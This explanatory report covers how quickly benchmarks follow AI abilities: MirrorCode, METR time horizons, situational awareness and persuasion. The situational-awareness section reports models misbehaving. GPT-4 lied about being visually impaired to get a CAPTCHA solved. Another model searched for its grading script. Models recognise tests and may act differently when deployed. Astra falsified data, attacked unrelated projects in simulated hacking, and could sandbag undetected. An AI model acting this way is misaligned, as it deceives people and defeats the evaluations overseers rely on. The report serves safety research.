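By 2026 agents could do more than fix bugs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, worked with METR on a benchmark for building entire programs, which came out in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In each task, the agent gets an existing program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can try any command to see what the program does, and it writes its own version to match. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

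To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing a list of expected answers. According to Epoch AI, the agent has no internet access, and scoring takes place on a separate system without the original program, so the new program can't pass commands along to the original.

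Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who did most of the work of building MirrorCode, said in an Epoch AI podcast before its release that he had envisioned "a really hard benchmark". By the time he spoke, models could already do many of the tasks from the project's early phase. When MirrorCode came out, at least one run had scored perfectly on 17 of the 25 programs (68%), and runs on four more had passed over 99% of the tests, according to Clark (2026) in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 466*.

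That count credits a program if any run succeeded. Averaged over runs, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% and GPT-5.5 solved 44%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Opus 4.7's best-known result is its version of gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The work took 14 hours and cost $251, and the designers think a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule.

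This probably explains a disagreement over the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them, but Clark quotes the designers as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a programming language of about 61,000 lines. Both can be right if the designers were counting a near-perfect copy as a success.

The results call for caution because the human working times are guesses, and the target programs are open source, so models may have memorised parts of them. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models succeeded on some programs they didn't seem to have memorised and failed on others they did. It concluded that memorisation had not dominated the results but might have contributed. The tasks also suit agents unusually well, since agents can run a working copy of the program to check what the new one should do.

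If MirrorCode counts as the first test of building whole programs, the lag depends heavily on the pass mark. The designers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, mostly on simple programs such as a calendar tool. At a pass mark of 30%, then, the test came about a year late. At 50%, the first model to pass is Opus 4.7, which was already available in May 2026, and the delay may be only a month or two. If The Decoder is right, the test came before any model could perfectly copy the largest programs.

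### Would the maintainers accept the fix?

A fix can pass every test and still not be good enough for any project to want it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes written by agents. These fixes covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

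By METR's figures, the models on average passed the automatic tests on 56% of the tasks, but maintainers would have accepted their fixes on only about 21%, which is 37% of the fixes that passed. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Dividing 37% by 68% to allow for this strictness gives 54%, so they would still have turned down a little under half of the models' passing fixes.

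Some of the rejections were over style, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the fix broke another part of the software or didn't solve the reported problem, even though every test had passed.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually revises after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The reviewers also had to judge old issues without their usual automatic checks. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time.

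Newer models may do better, though they still fall short on some real work. In November 2026, Hong described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, not all of which involved software. None met the institute's standard for an employee.

The lag also changes if the ability is defined as writing a fix that the maintainers would accept, which is what a project needs. SWE-bench doesn't test that, and METR published the first sizeable evaluation of it in March 2026. If the pass mark is 20%, at least one of the five models had the ability, since they averaged 21%. All five were out by September 2025, so the test came at least five months after the ability. METR had run a smaller check earlier, on 18 tasks, but its own staff did the reviewing.

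## Second case: completing long tasks alone

Rebuilding gotree would take a person weeks, by Epoch AI's estimate, while a typical human fix in SWE-bench changed a few dozen lines. To work alone on the longer job, an agent has to keep track of what it has tried, notice its own mistakes and recover from them. Small errors also add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake, would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

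A long task in this sense is one that can't be divided into short, independent tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

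A testable statement of the ability is "Given a self-contained task that takes a skilled person an hour, the agent completes it without help at least half the time." Each task length defines a separate ability, with its own date of first appearance.

### The first tests

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became an independent non-profit in December 2023, according to Wikipedia. In the summer of 2023 the team published a pilot set of twelve tasks to test whether an agent could gain resources and copy itself to other computers. Agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest ones.

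RE-Bench followed in November 2024. It compares agents with human engineers on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, each of which takes an expert about eight hours. METR's larger collection, HCAST, came out in 2025 and covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its tasks range from a one-minute fact lookup on Wikipedia to work that takes about 30 hours.

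None of these collections could put an early language model and a modern agent on the same scale. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.) proposed a scale that could, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

### How to measure a time horizon

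METR first timed professionals with about five years' experience on average as they attempted the tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a length of two hours. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.

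Next, METR connects the model to a program that lets it use a computer and has the model attempt every task, currently six times each. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If $p(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the curve is

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

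The fraction on the left is the odds of success, and doubling the task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds by $\beta$. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, a factor of 16, while the length doubles four times. The odds therefore halve with each doubling. Two doublings from 15 minutes bring them to 1 to 1, so the time horizon is one hour, even though the agent never tried a one-hour task. The whole curve looks like this:

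| Human working time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

Real results never sit exactly on such a curve, so METR uses logistic regression to find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that fit best. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, since a model that can make a small crossword can probably make a slightly bigger one.

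The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. This agent's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the real models' 80% horizons were about a fifth of their 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR reports that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

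The human times also depend on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues took some tasks from METR's own code, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore compares a model's horizon to the work of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

### Running the test on old models

HCAST's shortest tasks take a person about a minute, which was too long for early language models. To measure those models, METR wrote 66 tasks that take a person one to thirty seconds. In one, the task is to pick out the shell script from four files, and the answer is "run.sh". METR wrote all 66 before seeing any model attempt them, so it could not have chosen questions to make the trend look neat.

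Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), GPT-2, from February 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or about ten and a half doublings, one every seven months. Kwa and colleagues got the same figure by fitting a line through all 13 models.

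The researchers also checked whether the trend was peculiar to their tasks. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of equal length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Growth was also exponential, and faster, on SWE-bench Verified, which came with rough estimates of how long each task takes a human.

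Models become harder to measure as they age. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the program that runs them. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before they became unavailable. The early part of the trend still depends on measurements from 2025.

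### Calculating the lag

The lag depends on how long a task must be to count as long. The table uses the March 2025 paper as the test and dates each ability by the first model METR measured at that length.

| Length of task completed half the time | First measured model | Lag to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | GPT-2, February 2019 | about 6 years |
| 3 minutes | GPT-4, March 2023 | 24 months |
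| 50 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 month |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | −11 months |

The six-year lag was in finding a way to compare GPT-2's performance on short questions, such as picking out a shell script, with a modern agent's performance on an afternoon's work. It wasn't a lag in testing long tasks, and anyone could have written the short questions in 2019. Six years somewhat overstates the delay, because nobody can see a trend in one model. By 2022, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have given three points on a graph, so researchers could have measured the growth perhaps three years before they did.

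Tests for tasks that really are long arrived on time or early. RE-Bench had eight-hour problems with human comparisons 15 months before a model reached an eight-hour horizon. ARC Evals was trying out agents in 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was a few minutes. METR's evaluators expected this ability and started building tests for it while models were still poor at it.

### Outgrowing the tasks

The test was available early, but it didn't stay useful for long. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and by the end of 2025 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Its first estimate of that point for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

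In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. The rest had estimated lengths, because timing people on day-long work is slow and expensive.

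Changing the tasks also changed the results for models already measured. The horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, growth since 2023 looked faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. The new figure lies within the old one's margin of error, but METR thought the change of tasks had probably shifted the trend slightly. METR wrote that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

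The larger set lasted only weeks. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a very wide interval. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter called the new set "nearly saturated". On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The measure had reached its limit 14 months after publication.

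A member of METR's staff had anticipated this early in the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The staff member no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and suspected that colleagues "might struggle" to create enough new software tasks to measure the agents.

### How accurate are the estimates?

METR publishes its data, and several outsiders reanalysed it in October and November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the results and shared by all 26 models in their data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models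 than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's graph shows both as a tenfold increase.

Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. Horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. This makes the GPT-4 row the least reliable in the table above, since a small change in a model's ability could move its horizon by many minutes.

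Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth was exponential. When they plotted each model's underlying ability without converting it to human time, the graph looked almost identical to METR's. So the trend may reflect general ability at software work well, even where the human times are doubtful. They warn that tasks longer than those in the data could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line model would miss.

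The human times are a separate source of error. METR treats each one as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or from someone's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who would have needed a long time often don't finish, so averaging only the successes makes a task look shorter than it is. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individuals differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

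The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The trend would change if the error depended on task length. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

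For measurement lag, an error in a horizon turns into an error in a date:

error in date = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of seven months, the date on which models reached any given task length is uncertain by about eight months either way. The one-month lag for 50-minute tasks could therefore be a clear delay or a clear lead, but a six-year lag would change little.

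Another dispute is about whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In 2025 Ord pointed out that METR's results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, which would give every agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that gets through the early stages of a long task has a relatively good chance of finishing it.

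Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve can't support this conclusion. In a simple example, half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The risk stays constant within each task, but the agent's average failure rate falls from 27% in the first hour to about 6% per hour between the fourth and the eighth, because by then most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. The same average curve could even come from risks that rise during each task.

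If an agent's repeated runs on the same task nearly always end the same way, much of the variation in its results must come from differences between tasks rather than bad luck during a run. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if METR's curve were right and the runs were independent. Zhao used this kind of agreement to test five leading models in METR's original data and found evidence against a falling risk. For Time Horizon 1.1, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and Zhao's method rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. Settling the question would take experiments that vary the length of a single task.

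This weakens any argument that uses the shape of the curve to predict how an agent would perform on a job far longer than the ones METR tested. It doesn't change the 50% point itself.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

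This agrees fairly well with the earlier measurements. Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached about 55 hours by the date of the update. Kwa and colleagues had expected models to reach a one-month horizon, which they counted as 167 hours of work, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the new doubling time holds, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours by the middle of 2027.

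The replacement lag was a little over six months, counting from the notice in May. During that time METR had no reliable way to measure the strongest models on its scale, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a result. Epoch AI's MirrorCode, whose tasks take weeks, partly filled the gap from June.

Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to the same report. Companies can train models on code and maths by having a computer check the answers, but such checking is much harder for work like choosing a research direction. Matt Putz,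 one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

Internal company records point to a similar weakness. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on this work, whereas METR's tasks suggested a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found an even larger difference at 80% success. Naam's figures put OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9, while an extrapolation of METR's chart gave nearly 27 hours for the best models.

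The extrapolation is a weak point because Naam estimated METR-style horizons from another index of AI ability rather than using METR's own measurements. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratio for OpenAI fell from 133 to 33. Some of the remaining gap may come from the human times, if OpenAI counted the hours its own researchers would need. Those researchers already know the project, and METR found that outsiders can take 5 to 18 times as long. A task that takes an insider 12 minutes could then take an outsider one to three and a half hours. Even so, the real work would still be harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length, as the tests of messiness had already suggested in 2025.

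## Third case: models' knowledge of themselves and their situation

A situationally aware model knows that it is a model, knows facts about itself, can tell whether people are testing it or using it for real work, and can act on that knowledge. Programmers wanted agents that could fix bugs and work alone for hours, but situational awareness was mainly a worry for safety researchers, who named it before any model clearly had it.

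Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, credit the term "situational awareness" to Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July of that year. Ngo and colleagues expected capable models to get better at working out which of the facts they had learned applied to themselves. They treat situational awareness as a skill that comes in degrees and that researchers can test through behaviour, with no implication that the model is conscious.

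*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for situational awareness. The model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like it, be able to recognise which stage it is in, and know that all this applies to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but he won't look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know a great deal about safety tests without connecting any of it to the conversation it is in.

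### From the first questions to a benchmark

The first test questions appeared in December 2022, five months after Cotra's essay, when Perez and colleagues asked models about their own design and training. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes their finding that the models were "not aware of at least some basic details regarding themselves". Ngo and colleagues, in a later version of their own paper, gave the same questions to the March 2023 release of GPT-4, which answered 85% correctly. But a model could also do well on such questions just by knowing how companies usually build language models.

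Meanwhile, the public had seen something that looked like self-knowledge. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that could search the web. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, asked what it thought of him. It found his posts about the leak and called him a potential threat. But its instructions had described what it was, and it got the information about him and the leak from search results. OpenAI's safety tests of an early GPT-4 provide a stronger example. The model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. According to Ngo and colleagues, it reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot, then told the person that it had a visual impairment.

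Berglund and colleagues still thought in September 2023 that models without chat training had very weak situational awareness, so they tested an ability it depends on, which they call out-of-context reasoning. A model with this ability that has read a paper about a safety test might recall the paper when it later takes the test, even if nothing in the prompt mentions it. The researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots. One document might state that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and another that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to "What's the weather like today?" To pass, the model had to reply in German, with no example to copy and no chance to write out its reasoning.

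GPT-3 failed when the researchers trained it in the standard way. It began to succeed once they paraphrased each description 300 times, and larger versions did better. It succeeded only partly when it had to combine two documents, as in the Pangolin example. The researchers were trying to measure one component of situational awareness before the full ability arrived. Their results can't show when situational awareness itself emerged, because the chatbots were fictional and GPT-3 had learned nothing about its own situation.

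*Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* (Laine, Meinke and Evans, 2023), presented at a workshop that December, introduced a dedicated benchmark with two sets of questions. One set asks models to judge how they could influence the world. The other asks whether a piece of text comes from a model's training, testing or ordinary use, and only the most capable models beat chance on it. Telling models in the prompt that they were language models raised their scores on the influence questions by 9 to 21 percentage points, so they evidently had some of the knowledge but hadn't applied it to themselves.

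In March 2024 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude 3 Opus had to answer a question about an out-of-place sentence hidden in a long collection of documents. Claude found the sentence, then speculated that someone had "inserted [it] as a joke or to test if I was paying attention" (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026, *EvalDetectBench*).

A larger team that included Laine, Meinke and Evans published the full Situational Awareness Dataset in July 2024. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some questions ask for facts about the model, while others require it to recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour or follow instructions that depend on which model it is. All 16 models the team tested beat chance. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, but it was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

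| Appearance date | Perez and colleagues' questions (December 2022) | Workshop benchmark (December 2023) | Full dataset (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | −2 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| GPT-4 (85% on the 2022 questions), March 2023 | −3 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Opus's remark, March 2024 | −15 months | −3 months | 4 months |

The GPT-4 row is the most useful because it is based on a measured score. It gives a lag of minus three months to the first questions and nine months to the first dedicated benchmark. But those questions cover only facts about the model, the easiest part of the definition. Claude's remark is closer to what the safety researchers had in mind, and the workshop benchmark already existed when Claude made it.

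### Why a named ability had to wait

Seventeen months passed between Cotra's essay and the workshop benchmark, although researchers knew what they were looking for. Part of the reason may be that early models would have scored too low for a benchmark to be useful. Low scores can't fully explain the delay, though, since SWE-bench came out when the best model could solve only 2% of its tasks.

SWE-bench could draw on thousands of bug reports that already had fixes. Nobody had a similar stock of questions about a model's situation. The right answer to "How many parameters do you have?" differs from model to model, and companies often keep such details secret.

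The ability was also too broad for a single test. Ngo and colleagues include in it knowing facts about the model, how human supervisors will react to an answer, and how people might be using other copies of the model. Researchers had to break this down into questions with checkable answers, which took seven categories in the full dataset.

Asking a model about its situation also prompts it to think about that situation, whereas Ngo and colleagues care most about models that use knowledge of themselves without prompting. A benchmark built from questions can show that a model has the knowledge, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would use it unasked.

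### Recognising a test

The most closely studied part of situational awareness is the ability to recognise an evaluation. In May 2025 Needham and colleagues published a benchmark for it with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and others from deployment (ordinary use). They showed each transcript to a model and asked which kind it was.

Li and colleagues updated this method in September 2026. Their model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. If $v_k$ is 1 when the answer to question $k$ points to an evaluation and 0 when it doesn't, the transcript's score over $K$ questions is

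$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Four such answers out of five give a score of 0.8. The researchers then calculate the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, counting ties as half. Perfect recognition gives an AUROC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does calling every transcript an evaluation.

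The best of the nine models in Needham and colleagues' study scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Li and colleagues also compared models from three companies over time, and each company's newest model did best.

Small choices in the method can change these results. Li and colleagues found that choosing questions to suit one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08, when their best and worst models differed by 0.13. The source of the deployment transcripts also mattered, as every model they used as a judge found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, whoever the user was.

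A more serious worry is that models may recognise only the format of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on the 500 chat conversations in Needham and colleagues' benchmark. The best model scored 0.714, against 0.819 for people. On prompts where some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. The result may not apply to the leading models, which are larger, but it shows how a model can get a respectable score by spotting multiple-choice questions.

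The lag for this narrower ability again depends on which test is counted. The workshop questions of December 2023 included identifying text from testing as a task, three months before Claude 3 Opus's remark. Needham and colleagues' dedicated benchmark came 14 months after the remark.

### From odd remarks to routine reports

By 2025, testers no longer had to ask models whether they were being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, recalls that his team first saw unprompted remarks about being tested in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February (Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). In an experimental model that OpenAI was training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% early in training to 20.6% late in training. The model also searched its files for the script that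 would grade it, which Hobbhahn had not predicted for 2025.

According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that autumn, reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Claude told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the unprompted form of the ability took about seven months to go from one outside tester's results to a prominent place in a release report.

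OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI re-ran past coding tasks in a simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports rates of 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum in Apollo Research's tests, which put models in situations that tempt them to deceive. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

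### Why this makes other tests less reliable

Berglund and colleagues warned in 2023 that situational awareness could make safety tests fail without anyone noticing, because a model that recognized a test could behave well during it and differently after release.

In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research concluded that, because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness and testing lasted only three days, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of another company's model for a similar reason.

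Bad behaviour also becomes harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, and in some runs Astra attacked software projects unrelated to the task. In its reasoning, it often considered that the setting might be a simulation. The institute noted that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. The institute couldn't yet tell how much considering this possibility affected Astra's actions.

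Tests of ability are also vulnerable, because a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when told to without alerting its monitors. Nobody has shown that it does so unprompted. If a model did, its ability would seem to appear later than it had, and the measured lag would be too short.

Hobbhahn says that good evaluations now take much longer to build because his team has to make each one convincing. Even a realistic test can fail if it contradicts a model's false beliefs. One evaluation required OpenAI's o4-mini to accept a story about its successor, but the model would not believe that its successor could be anything other than GPT-5, so the team had to change the whole set-up. Every new test of deception or sabotage now includes this extra work, so a test that might once have been ready when the model was released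 can arrive after it.

### How much do the remarks show?

A model's remark that it is being tested is weak evidence of a stable ability to recognize tests. Apollo Research's own figures for how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes such remarks range from Hobbhahn's 1% or 2% to as much as a third of runs in some tests of scheming. OpenAI's monitor also flagged evaluation awareness in 0.76% of the original coding sessions, which were real work rather than tests.

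A model's silence about being tested is also poor evidence that it hasn't noticed. In each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7. They then gave the models 1,000 questions from an honesty test and checked the answers for remarks about being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers had none. The strength of the pattern on a given prompt was only weakly related to whether the model made a remark, with correlations below 0.19. Part of the mismatch could arise because the internal measure picks up the format of the prompt, as the models in Nayan and colleagues' experiment did. But when Heidari's team artificially strengthened the pattern in four of the models, remarks became more common, so the two are connected.

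It matters more whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence conflicts. Hobbhahn describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which the researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being evaluated increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them reduced it. Anthropic got a similar result with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted and removed such thoughts in open reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. In another study, reported in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than one percentage point.

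An experiment by Nayan and colleagues suggests why the effect is hard to isolate. They gave harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied 18.0% of the time. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they added to the prompt that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they added instead that the situation was real. If the models had been behaving well only because they were being graded, the two messages should have had opposite effects. The models may have become more careful at any hint that the answer mattered.

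OpenAI ran a related check on GPT-6 Astra. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, it had about 57% fewer. The improvement therefore isn't explained by Astra mentioning in its reasoning that it was being tested, though it could still have recognised the tests without saying so.

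One way around the problem is to train a model to have a known habit that depends on recognition. Researchers have trained one to add optional labels called type hints to its Python code when it classifies a situation as an evaluation, and to leave them out in deployment. The code then shows how the model has classified the situation, even if its output never mentions a test. This works for a model trained for the purpose, but ordinary models have no known habit to check. In September 2026, Li and colleagues still listed measuring whether models act on their recognition without being asked as an open problem. If that is the ability that matters, and Sonnet 4.5 had it, the lag had reached a year and was still growing.

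## Fourth case: persuasion

Researchers had to invent questions to test models' self-knowledge, but they already had a method for measuring persuasion. Social scientists have long asked people for their opinions before and after presenting them with an argument. However, this method requires human participants, and usually new ones for each model.

The word "persuasion" also covers three abilities with separate histories:

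- In persuasive writing, a model produces a text that moves readers' opinions towards a given claim.
- In persuasive conversation, it changes a person's opinion by talking with them and answering their objections.
- Willingness means that the model tries when someone asks it to argue for something harmful.

A model can have one of these without the others. It might write a good essay but handle objections badly, or be very persuasive and still refuse to argue for terrorism.

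### Persuasive writing

The first experiment came within a year of GPT-3's release. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology released a study on 19 May 2021 of whether GPT-3 could help run disinformation campaigns. The study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, describes six tasks, one of which was changing people's views. GPT-3 wrote short messages about the withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China, and people chose which ones to use. After survey respondents read five messages about China, the share opposed to sanctions doubled.

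Since people had picked the messages, the result reflects the work of both GPT-3 and its editors. According to a summary by Anthropic, a later experiment by Bai and colleagues (2023) found GPT-3's arguments as persuasive as human ones on six controversial issues, including smoking bans. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3's propaganda persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda from Iran or Russia. That study came out almost four years after GPT-3.

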